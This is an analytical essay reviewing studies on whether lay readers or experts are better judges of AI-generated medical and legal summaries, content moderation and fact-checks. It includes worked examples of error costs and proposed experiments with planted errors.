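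This supports only a qualified version of matching users. The successful juries were made up of people who had shown some knowledge and could argue with one another, so they were closer to informed users than to a random sample. A jury of three ordinary users of the platform ranked well below the experts. The study was also about misleading content, and people might want experts to judge a false claim about vaccines but prefer their neighbours to judge whether a joke goes too far.

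Perceived legitimacy matters in practice because people are more likely to comply with an institution they accept, even when a decision goes against them. But it isn't evidence that the institution decides well. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, participants rated the expert panel higher even though its decisions were as random as everyone else's. Perceived legitimacy also doesn't show that the institution has a right to decide. Pan and colleagues separate legitimacy as acceptance from legitimacy as justification, and Estlund's test for justification is whether reasonable people could accept an arrangement. An average rating can be high even if a mistreated minority has good reason to reject the arrangement.

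Martel and colleagues suggest that platforms could train moderation algorithms on the judgments of well-regarded panels, which would give the algorithms some of the panels' legitimacy. They didn't test this, and participants rated a plain algorithm little better than a coin flip. If users see only that a machine removed their comment, they might not care whose judgments it learned from.

### Measuring the harm from each mistake

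Much of the dispute between matching users and matching experts comes down to which of them makes the more harmful mistakes. Suppose a post has a probability p of being harmful. Leaving up a harmful post does an amount of harm L, and removing a harmless one does an amount R. Removal does less harm on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + L)

If removing a harmless post is as bad as leaving up a harmful one, a moderator should remove a post when it is more likely than not to be harmful. But one mistake is often worse than the other. Offering a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little damage, while ignoring a person in danger can be fatal. If ignoring them is 99 times worse, the platform should offer help even when the probability of danger is only 1%. It shouldn't wait until most readers are worried, even if most readers are usually right.

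To find out who makes which mistakes, researchers would need to have several groups judge the same posts. Barnoy did this with users, professionals and an AI system, but not with the people the comments targeted. In a fuller study, researchers might show several hundred posts, with their threads, to a representative sample of users, members of the groups the posts target, and relevant specialists. Participants would judge separately whether a post is offensive, whether it is illegal or signals danger, and whether it should be removed.

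The researchers would then track the effects of the posts on which the groups disagreed. If posts that only the targeted group objects to often lead to harassment or drive people off the forum, the majority is missing harm. If posts that only the experts object to do no more harm than posts nobody objects to, the experts have probably been enforcing a preference. The researchers would have to look just as hard for harm from wrongful removals, such as users who stop posting about their own experience of racism because a filter keeps deleting the slurs they quote.

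Such a study would be difficult to run because removing a post also prevents the harm researchers want to measure, and no platform should leave up an apparent suicide note to see what happens. Researchers could instead compare similar posts that moderators reached after ten minutes and after ten hours, or similar forums with different rules. That would help with doxxing and threats, where the harm is fairly concrete. It would help less with rudeness, since members of two forums could agree on how much distress an insult causes and still disagree about whether lively argument is worth that distress.

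## Medical summaries: can patients see the errors?

Unlike forum members, who can decide how much rudeness they will put up with, patients can't decide whether the spots on a scan are lung cancer or bowel cancer that has spread. Developers and hospitals still ask patients to rate medical summaries. A patient who gives a summary five out of five probably found it easy to read, but may not have understood their condition.

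Magni and colleagues chose ten reports on breast scans, ranging from normal results to probable cancers, and had GPT-4 simplify each in 50 words. At two hospitals in Milan, 314 patients compared the AI versions with the radiologists' originals without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI version in 63% of their 2,965 evaluations and rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for comprehensibility 68.1% of the time, against 40.4% for the original.

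Twenty physicians, half of them breast radiologists, read the same ten pairs. They preferred the radiologist's text for themselves in 74% of evaluations but judged the AI text better for patients in 81%. They found no major errors, such as failing to mention which breast was affected. But they rated the AI text only slightly or moderately correct in 28% of evaluations, and potentially misleading in 21 of the 200.

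We can't tell whether the patients noticed any of this. The questionnaire covered simplicity, comprehensibility and empathy but not accuracy, and nobody tested what the patients had understood. It is also hard to tell how many texts were misleading. The 20 physicians made 21 objections to the ten AI texts, which could mean that about two physicians objected to each text or that nearly all of them objected to the same one. The physicians also knew which texts came from the AI, which may have made them harsher. The model was the version of GPT-4 available in February 2024, so a current model might do better.

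### Feeling informed and being informed

Patients usually report that AI summaries help them understand. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 38 studies. On a scale from 1 to 5, patients and other lay readers rated their own understanding at 2.16 for the original reports and 4.04 for the AI versions.

Researchers who test understanding find smaller gains. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, a fairly recent model, to simplify one brain scan report. They randomly gave 803 people either the original or the simplified version, then a quiz marked out of 7. Readers of the original averaged 5.61 and readers of the AI version 5.78, a difference that is tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. The quiz left little room for a larger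 gain, since readers of the original already scored 80%. More than four-fifths of the participants had a university degree, and less educated readers might gain more. The simpler text made no difference to anxiety.

Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, measured confidence and understanding in the same people. Four patients read 30 reports on head, neck and spine scans, and then GPT-4's summaries of them. After each text, they said how confident they were that they understood it and what they thought the radiologist's main point was.

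| Patients' responses | Original report | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Confident of having understood | 26% | 98% |
| Named the same main point as the radiologist | 60% | 74% |

With the original reports, patients found the main point but were not confident that they understood in at least a third of the responses. With the summaries, they were confident but had missed the main point in about a quarter. The summaries improved understanding, but they raised confidence so much more that patients went from underconfident to overconfident. However, the sample was very small, with only four volunteers from a hospital's patient council, and some of the improvement may have come from reading about the same scan twice.

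Readers can even understand one summary less well than another and still rate it just as highly. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of 50 medical research papers. Each paper had one plain-language summary written by people and six written by GPT-4 under different instructions, such as to be simple or to be faithful to the source. The researchers recruited 150 lay people online. Each read a summary, answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and findings, and rated the summary on qualities such as simplicity and coherence.

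Readers rated the AI and human summaries about the same, but answered the questions more accurately after reading the human ones. Standard readability formulas, which count things like sentence length, wrongly predicted that the AI summaries would be easier. Recall did not differ significantly. The questions were the same for every version, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from what GPT-4 left out rather than how clearly it wrote. But a reader who can't answer a question because the summary omitted the answer is still less well informed, and the ratings didn't reflect that.

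Still, readers who rated a summary higher tended to answer more questions correctly. Guo and colleagues estimate that a rating one standard deviation higher went with a score about 4 percentage points higher. Each reader answered three questions, so that is roughly one extra correct answer for every eight readers.

Ratings predict understanding but do not reflect the difference between human and AI summaries, possibly because people who concentrate both understand more and find the text clearer, whichever version they read. If so, ratings would help a developer find confused readers but not choose between two summaries. Self-assessed expertise was also unreliable. Readers who called themselves experts on a summary's topic got the fewest questions right, apparently because they spent less time on the task.

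Patients can find a text clearer without trusting it more. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients who didn't know which text was which found AI summaries much clearer and more useful than the original reports, but no more trustworthy. To find out whether patients trust accurate texts more than inaccurate ones, researchers have to show them some that contain errors.

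### When the content is wrong

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions that people had sent to doctors on a health website and used GPT-3, now a very old model, to answer them as well. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. They then recruited 300 lay people for three experiments. In one, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and were right about half the time. In another, 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

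| Lay readers' judgments | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The inaccurate AI answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on every measure. In one case, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under their skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described how to drain the air around it. GPT-3 said that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", which sounds like sensible caution to a reader who doesn't know the cause.

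The result is weaker evidence against lay readers' judgment than it first appears. They rated the accurate AI answers above the inaccurate ones on all four measures, though by small margins. The doctors' answers used for comparison were also easy to beat, since some were hurried and full of typing errors. The accuracy labels are questionable too. An answer could count as inaccurate if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", and these physicians knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the "inaccurate" answers that lay readers trusted may therefore have been more accurate than their labels suggest.

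A clearer test uses questions with a definite answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each participant judged twelve photographs, with and without an AI's verdict, and the AI was wrong on two of them. Some participants saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the verdict, similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images.

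| What came with the AI's verdict | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only its confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. But most of the harm came from the verdict itself, as a wrong verdict caused a 14.6-point drop even without an explanation.

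The AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so the explanations still helped on average. If the AI is right a proportion a of the time, the average change in accuracy with written explanations is

13.4a − 21.1(1 − a)

This is positive whenever a is above about 0.61. With ten correct verdicts out of twelve, it is about 7.7 points, which matches the overall gain Xu and colleagues report. The formula assumes people would react the same way to a less accurate AI, but they might not if they noticed its mistakes. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Across all four conditions, most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which is useful but less important than recognising cancer.

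Readers can't easily tell from the quality of an explanation when the AI is wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the study, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma and cited the mole's mismatched halves in its written explanation. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a lay reader who checked the photograph against the explanation would have become more convinced of the wrong answer.

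### Do doctors catch the errors?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and found that wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, says expertise protects doctors because they can check an explanation against what they already know. Lead author Orson Xu says that for less experienced people, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

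This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the skin disease in a photograph, with hundreds of possible answers, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Bad advice can't lower accuracy on cases a doctor would have got wrong anyway, so it could do little to lower theirs. A better comparison is with 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, so experience does seem to help. But the physicians also deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, especially if it came with a written explanation.

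Physicians know more than patients, but a model's errors can still lead them to abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians got 70.8% of cases right on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Physicians resisted 92% of the wrong advice when they thought none of the model's cited sources supported it, but only 35% when they thought at least one did.

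So developers shouldn't assume that a doctor who approves an AI summary has caught its errors. It would be better for doctors to list what the summary should contain before they read it, as the physicians who chose key facts for hospital discharge summaries did. Most patients don't have the medical knowledge to do this.

### An accurate summary can fail too

Defenders of patients' ratings can reply that experts are poor judges of what patients can follow. Magni and colleagues cite research finding that American radiology reports require about thirteen years of schooling, while the average American adult reads at an eighth-grade level. Radiologists who want accurate summaries may also insist on words that patients don't know. In the study by Sunshine and colleagues, radiologists were uncomfortable with "lump" for "nodule" and "thinning" for "osteopenia". Some of these objections seem to be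 about professional style, but others are about substance, such as the objection to calling a brain volume at the 6th percentile "a bit below average". A patient couldn't tell from that summary that about 94% of comparable people have a larger brain volume.

Patients also differ from one another, so experts who write for an imagined average patient will misjudge what some of them need. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) compared simpler and more complex summaries of research papers in three experiments with about 200 people each. Readers new to a topic generally did best with the simplest version, but readers who already knew something about the topic were more likely to skip parts of that version, most often the part about the study's limitations. Someone who has lived with a disease for ten years may want more detail than someone who learned about it yesterday, and patients'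 own ratings could show this.

A large trial shows that an AI can fail its users badly even when it can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of imaginary medical problems. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

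When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did just as well as these participants at choosing what to do and better at naming conditions.

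Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's opening message left out important details. Two people used similar words to describe symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

More information was lost between the chatbots' replies and the users' final answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but users included one in their final answers only about half as often. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users were therefore only slightly better at picking out the relevant suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

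This trial supports matching experts, because lay people had trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones. But it also shows that a developer can't rely on expert-approved answers alone. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on medical exam questions, while fewer than 20% of their users gave a correct answer. Testing with simulated patients, played by a language model, didn't reveal the problem either. They did better than real people, and their results hardly predicted which cases real people would find difficult.

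*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the trial took place in 2024 and that OpenAI says it has since corrected some of the problems. Current models may ask better questions, so the trial is worth repeating. Riddle also quotes Robert Wachter, a doctor who encourages patients to use these tools because their advice is "substantially better than nothing". That is a good argument for someone with no other source of help, but most people in the trial's control group had a search engine, and the chatbots did not improve on it.

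A developer may therefore have to weigh accuracy against clarity. Suppose 100 patients read radiologists' reports that are always right, but only 60 understand them. Another 100 read AI summaries, of which 5 are wrong, and 80 understand what they read. About 76 of the second group learn something true about their condition, compared with 60 of the first, so the AI summaries appear better.

But misleading a patient is more serious than confusing one. Many of the 40 patients who couldn't follow the radiologist's report know they didn't understand it, so they can ask somebody. About 4 readers of the AI summaries have learned something false and have no reason to ask. Patients in Sunshine and colleagues' study were rarely confident about the original reports and almost always confident about the summaries, which suggests that this difference is real. A developer who counts only how many patients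 understood their summary would miss this difference.

### Planting errors on purpose

To test whether patients can see errors in summaries, researchers would have to insert the errors themselves, because serious errors are too rare to wait for. Alabed and colleagues estimate from two studies that 7.2% of AI-simplified radiology reports contain an error of some kind, but only 0.9% contain a clinically significant one. At the 0.9% rate, a study with ten summaries has about a 91% chance of containing no serious error (0.991¹⁰ ≈ 0.91). Patients in such a study could give every summary the top rating without having missed anything important.

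Better models would make serious errors even rarer, but current models still make them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, especially in urgent cases.

A researcher could take summaries that radiologists have checked and make copies that each contain one known error. The errors should be of several kinds, because patients may be good at catching some kinds. Patients know which knee hurts and which tablets they take, so they might spot a mistake about either faster than a doctor would. They are less likely to notice that a summary has changed "probably benign" to "benign", or that it has called secondary tumours "lung cancer spots". *Perceived communication quality of a standardized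 neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (2026) lists lost nuance, poorly conveyed uncertainty and shifts in meaning among the risks of simplifying reports, and a summary can have any of these problems and still be easy to read.

Each participant would receive either a correct summary or an altered one, chosen at random. They would rate it, take a quiz marked against the original report, and say what they would do next, such as phone the hospital today or wait for their appointment. The researcher would wait until after these steps to mention that some summaries contained an error and ask whether theirs did, because asking earlier would make participants more suspicious than patients usually are.

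The test should measure how often participants flag correct summaries as well as altered ones, because someone who distrusts every summary catches every error. If participants flag 40% of the altered summaries and 35% of the correct ones, they can hardly tell the two apart. Doctors should do the same task, once with only the summary and once with the original report as well, to show whether they catch more errors because of their training or because they can check the summary against the report. For safety, participants should read about imaginary patients, or about a condition they don't have, and learn what the errors were before they leave. This would make the test less realistic, since people probably read their own results more carefully, and perhaps more anxiously.

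If patients' ratings fell whenever an error damaged their understanding, developers could reasonably use those ratings to choose between summaries, even on accuracy. If the ratings stayed the same while quiz scores and decisions got worse, someone with medical knowledge would have to check for the errors. Developers could also use the decisions to see which errors need the most checking. A patient who reads the wrong dose may take it that evening, while one who wrongly believes they have lung cancer may still keep the same appointment with an oncologist, who can correct the mistake.

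## Legal summaries: can readers judge them?

The words of a lease create the tenant's duties, so a summary that changes a word can describe a different agreement. The wording of a scan report, by contrast, doesn't change the tumour it describes. Tenants have an advantage over patients because they can check a summary against the lease itself, but people often want a summary because they find the original too hard or too long to read.

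Take a twelve-month lease at £1,000 a month, with this clause:

> The tenant may end this lease early by giving two months' written notice, provided that no rent is owing when the notice is given.

An AI system might turn this into "Plans change, and that's fine! You can leave early as long as you give two months' notice." A tenant would probably rate that highly, since it is short, friendly and answers their question. A lawyer would reject it because it leaves out two conditions that determine whether the notice is valid. If the tenant gives notice after four months, while £40 behind on the rent, and moves out two months later, the notice may be invalid, and the landlord could then claim £6,000 in rent for the remaining six months.

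An accurate version doesn't have to be much longer: "You can leave early if you give two months' notice in writing and owe no rent on the day you give it." A tenant might like this version just as much, but would have to read the clause to know it was the better summary.

### How legal summaries go wrong

A legal summary can mislead without containing anything false if it leaves out a condition or exception. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, therefore treats omission separately from hallucination (inventing facts, cases or laws). Thirteen language models judged whether statements, including summaries of rulings, were true or false, and three attorneys checked the answer key. Detecting omissions was one of the models' main weaknesses, so a developer who relies on an LLM judge to find missing conditions may overlook some.

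Other errors misstate how binding a rule is. For example, a lease might require the tenant to report leaks within 24 hours, but the summary says only that they "can" do so.

A summary of a court ruling can also confuse who said what. A ruling contains the holding, which is what the court decided about the law, but it may describe each side's arguments, the lower court's decision and the views of dissenting judges as well. A summary that presents a dissent as the holding states the opposite of what the court decided. The reader is unlikely to notice, because a dissent can be as well argued as the majority's opinion.

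### When readers liked the summary and learned more

Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*, provide some of the better evidence for trusting readers. In 2023 they had GPT-4 summarise 15 prominent U.S. Supreme Court decisions at a seventh-grade reading level (about age 12). They recruited 120 people, half of them without a college degree. Each person read about five cases, and for each saw either the AI summary or one by legal professionals from Justia, a legal information website.

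Nearly all participants (96%) could identify the area of law. About 80% of those who read the AI summary correctly identified which way the Court had ruled, for example for or against abortion rights, compared with roughly 70% of those who read Justia's. Participants also found the AI summaries clearer, more often thought the level of detail was right, and were more willing to send them to a friend. These preferences were stronger among people without a college degree. Ash and colleagues conclude that AI summaries narrow a gap in comprehension, but they compared education groups only on the ratings, not on correct answers.

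In the medical studies, ratings and understanding often didn't rise together, but here they did. One reason is that the Justia summaries were hard to read. On the Flesch scale, which uses word and sentence length and gives easier text a higher score, they scored about 30 and the AI summaries 65. Even the Court's own official summaries scored about 40. Ash and colleagues didn't ask a lawyer to write for 12-year-olds, so their experiment compares plain writing with dense writing at least as much as it compares AI with experts. Plain writing could easily improve both ratings and understanding.

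The test was also undemanding. The question about the ruling had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. If a share k of readers know the answer and the rest guess, the share who answer correctly is

k + (1 − k)/2

A score of 80% then means that about 60% knew the answer, and a score of 70% means that about 40% did. That is a considerable improvement, but only on the most basic fact about a ruling.

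Ash and colleagues also wrote the questions themselves, and they had told GPT-4 to begin each summary with a high-level account of the case that might include the area of law. They didn't ask about exceptions, reasons or what the Court had left undecided, all of which a simplified summary is more likely to get wrong. They accept that their summaries are less precise in order to be more accessible, though a legal professional who knew the cases read them all and found them faithful.

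That professional seems to have missed some mistakes. The AI summary of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, attributes four principles about marriage that the Court relied on to the couples who brought the case. In another case, a concrete company sued a union over damage during a strike. The AI summary concludes that the company's "claims were valid", but the Court had only assumed the allegations were true and decided that federal labour law didn't block the lawsuit at that stage. A third summary defines "penumbras" as the shadows in an eclipse, although the word appears nowhere else in it. GPT-4 apparently took the word from its instructions, which gave "penumbras" as an example of legal jargon to explain.

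A reader who wrongly believed the concrete company had proved its claims would still know that the Court ruled against the union, and so would answer the question correctly. Ratings and scores could therefore rise together even when a summary contained a serious legal error.

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) avoided one of these problems by writing the questions without seeing the simplified texts. The researchers, who work at Google, used its Gemini models to simplify 31 short texts on law and other subjects while keeping as much of the content as possible. They tested 4,563 people, excluding anyone with an educational background in the subject they would read about. On legal texts, readers of the simplified versions scored 3.5 percentage points higher than readers of the originals and were more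 confident in their answers. Simpler wording therefore seems to help, but each question had five options, so the gain isn't directly comparable with the one Ash and colleagues found.

To develop their system, Guidroz and colleagues set a penalty of 4 for adding something false but only 2 for losing a claim or a nuance. They acknowledge that these weights are subjective, and a tenant who owes £6,000 because a summary left out a condition might set a higher penalty for omissions.

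### Acting on advice from a hidden source

People don't always prefer the text that is easier to read. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) examined legal advice rather than summaries. ChatGPT-4o and three specialist lawyers answered 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. In two of the three experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

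| | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the other source's when they didn't know which was which. When they did know, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the third experiment, another 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart and did only a little better than guessing.

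The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but scored as harder to read, so readability can't explain the preference. Schneiders and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which they didn't test. Participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They may also have been swayed by tone, since lawyers tend to hedge while AI answers often sound confident.

The researchers also didn't check whether any of the advice was correct, so the result doesn't show whether participants preferred better or worse advice. One question came from a tenant whose landlord had allowed a dog and later pointed to a "no pets" clause. The AI answered that the landlord's spoken permission might have changed the contract, if the tenant could prove it. The lawyer thought this would be hard to argue, and warned that if the lease requires changes to be in writing, the courts will enforce that requirement.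 The AI sensibly recommended a housing charity, but it didn't tell the tenant to check the lease for such a requirement. A reader who has never heard of one wouldn't know that the warning was missing.

The lawyer's answer is close to what legal experts recommend for AI systems. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 20 legal experts, who generally wanted AI to provide information and help people find the right questions to ask, not to give a definite verdict. A user who wanted a verdict might rate such an answer poorly.

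### Summaries written for one side

A summary can also mislead by favouring one side, even if every sentence in it is true. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two language models summarise 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court rulings, both with no role specified and from the point of view of roles such as judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer. For the defence lawyer role, they instructed the models to present arguments that supported the client and to rebut likely objections, so some slant was part of the task.

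Summaries written for a client's lawyer included fewer of the ruling's facts than neutral summaries did, even when they were longer. In criminal cases, OpenAI's o1 wrote an average of 670 words for the defence and 337 when given no role. The summaries differed less consistently in how much of the court's reasoning they included.

Cho and colleagues measured slant as the share of a ruling's favourable facts that a summary included minus the share of its unfavourable ones. If a ruling contains ten facts favourable to the defence and ten unfavourable, a summary with six of the favourable facts and five of the unfavourable ones scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The defence summaries scored only 0.012 or 0.041 on average, depending on which AI model scored them. Summaries with no role leaned slightly further towards the defence, at 0.047 and 0.048.

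By that measure, the role hardly mattered. But three people with Swiss legal training also read summaries of ten of the cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The sample is tiny, and the three agreed only moderately. Still, the discrepancy makes sense, because a summary can mention an awkward fact and then explain it away, which counting facts wouldn't detect.

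A lawyer preparing a case may want a one-sided summary, but such a summary is more dangerous for a landlord who doesn't realise it was written for landlords and may rate it highly because it makes their case look strong. The models in this study were following instructions, which is different from sycophancy. Cho and colleagues worry that future systems will infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant summaries without being asked, but they didn't test this.

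### How often do lawyers check?

Few researchers have asked lawyers to judge AI summaries. Akter, Çano and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization*, reviewed 123 papers from a search in July 2024. They report that 20% of studies used human evaluation and that "only 9% of these studies" used legal experts. Read literally, that is about two of the 24 or 25 papers with human evaluation. They probably meant 9% of all 123 papers, which is 11 papers, because no whole number out of 24 or 25 rounds to 9%.

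About 95% of the papers that proposed a summarisation method instead reported ROUGE, a score based on how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Suppose the reference is "You must give notice in writing." A summary that says "You may give notice in writing" shares five of its six words but turns a duty into an option. "Send the landlord a letter" is much closer in meaning but shares none. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) also describes such scores as inadequate, and uses a list of individual facts to help people compare summaries.

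When researchers consult legal experts, they often score clarity and correctness separately. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) had three reviewers decide by majority whether a summary was intelligible, complete and free of errors in legal reasoning, among other things. They concluded that summaries from a small model weren't yet good enough for practical use. *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), which summarises Indian consumer disputes, follows legal experts' advice to score details such as dates and amounts separately from oversimplification, meaning the loss of essential elements. The friendly summary of the lease would score well on details, because it gives the correct notice period, but badly on oversimplification.

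Researchers are still using expert evaluation. For example, *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) asks law experts whether summaries of Indian judgments contain the essential information and match the original. But very few studies seem to have lawyers and lay readers judge the same legal summaries, so we don't know how often lay readers would miss errors that lawyers catch.

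### Asking readers what they would do

Researchers could find out by running the planted-error test proposed for medicine on legal summaries, with lawyers in place of doctors. A contract often fixes the consequences of a decision, so questions about what readers would do can have a definite right answer. Lawyers would write these questions from the original document, before seeing any summaries. For the lease, they might ask, "You are £40 behind on the rent and want to move out early. What should you do first?" The right answer is to pay the £40, but someone who had read only the friendly summary would probably tell the landlord they were leaving.

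The researchers should include accurate summaries that lawyers wrote at the same reading level as the AI's. Otherwise, they could mistake the benefit of plain writing for a benefit of AI. For court rulings, they could also give people a one-sided summary and ask them what the other side would argue.

If lay readers mark down faulty summaries only when they have the original in front of them, developers should give raters the original. Even then, whether readers catch an error may well depend on what kind it is. Most people could probably compare a summary with a lease and spot that "must" had become "may", but to notice that a summary of a ruling had swapped the holding and the dissent, they would need to know how to find each in the ruling.

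## Fact-checking: do many lay judgments add up to an expert one?

If a summary of a lease leaves out a condition, a hundred tenants who read only the summary will all miss it. Adding readers helps only if they know different things or make different mistakes. Fact-checking is a good place to see whether they do, because many of its questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a video shows this year's protest or last year's. Groups of lay people sometimes match professional fact-checkers.

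### Why a crowd can beat its members

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how this can happen. Suppose 25 people each judge a claim true or false, each has the same probability p of being right, and nobody's mistakes are connected with anybody else's. The majority is right if at least 13 people are right, so we add up the probabilities of exactly 13 correct votes, exactly 14, and so on:

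P(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(25 − k), for k from 13 to 25

If 25 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time. A larger crowd would do better in the first case and worse in the second.

This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, depends on the mistakes being independent, but people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of claims are ordinary ones that each person gets right 70% of the time, and the other 20% are clever fakes that each person gets right 20% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 25 people gets about 98% of the ordinary claims right but almost none of the fakes, for a total of 79%, and even a much larger crowd could not do better than 80%.

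Partisanship also leads people to make the same mistakes. Suppose a false claim flatters one party, and 40% of that party's supporters and 80% of its opponents recognise that it is false. A majority of 25 supporters would be right about 15% of the time, but a majority of 12 supporters and 13 opponents would be right about 89% of the time. Balancing a crowd politically can therefore make it much more accurate, though not on claims that mislead both parties.

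### Two experiments with different results

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested politically balanced crowds on 207 articles from Facebook. Facebook's systems had selected articles that dealt with civic or health topics, looked likely to be misleading, or were spreading widely. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, and half the participants also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

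The three professionals often disagreed. They could call an article true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell. They all gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles and three different answers for 8.7%. Their more detailed accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. For political articles, the average correlation was 0.56.

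| Whose accuracy ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One fact-checker with another | 0.62 |
| 12 lay people who didn't see the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.57 |
| 8 lay people who saw the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.58 |
| 22 lay people who saw the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.66 |

Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professionals. Their comparison is a little generous to the crowd, though. They compared it with the average of three fact-checkers, in which individual errors partly cancel, but compared the fact-checkers with one another one at a time. If a fourth fact-checker's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of each of the three, their correlation with the average would be

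0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

So the crowd of 22 probably did slightly worse than a fourth professional would have. That is still impressive for people who had read only a headline and an opening sentence. Ten such ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. This could mean that Democrats judged the articles better or that the fact-checkers shared their leanings, and we can't tell which when the fact-checkers' ratings are the standard for accuracy. Either way, a crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced crowd of 26.

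Godel, Sanderson and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021). They explain in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) that they chose popular articles from low-quality websites known for publishing false stories. Professional fact-checkers and about 90 American adults evaluated each article within 72 hours of its publication. The researchers collected 12,883 lay evaluations of 135 articles and combined them into hundreds of possible crowds.

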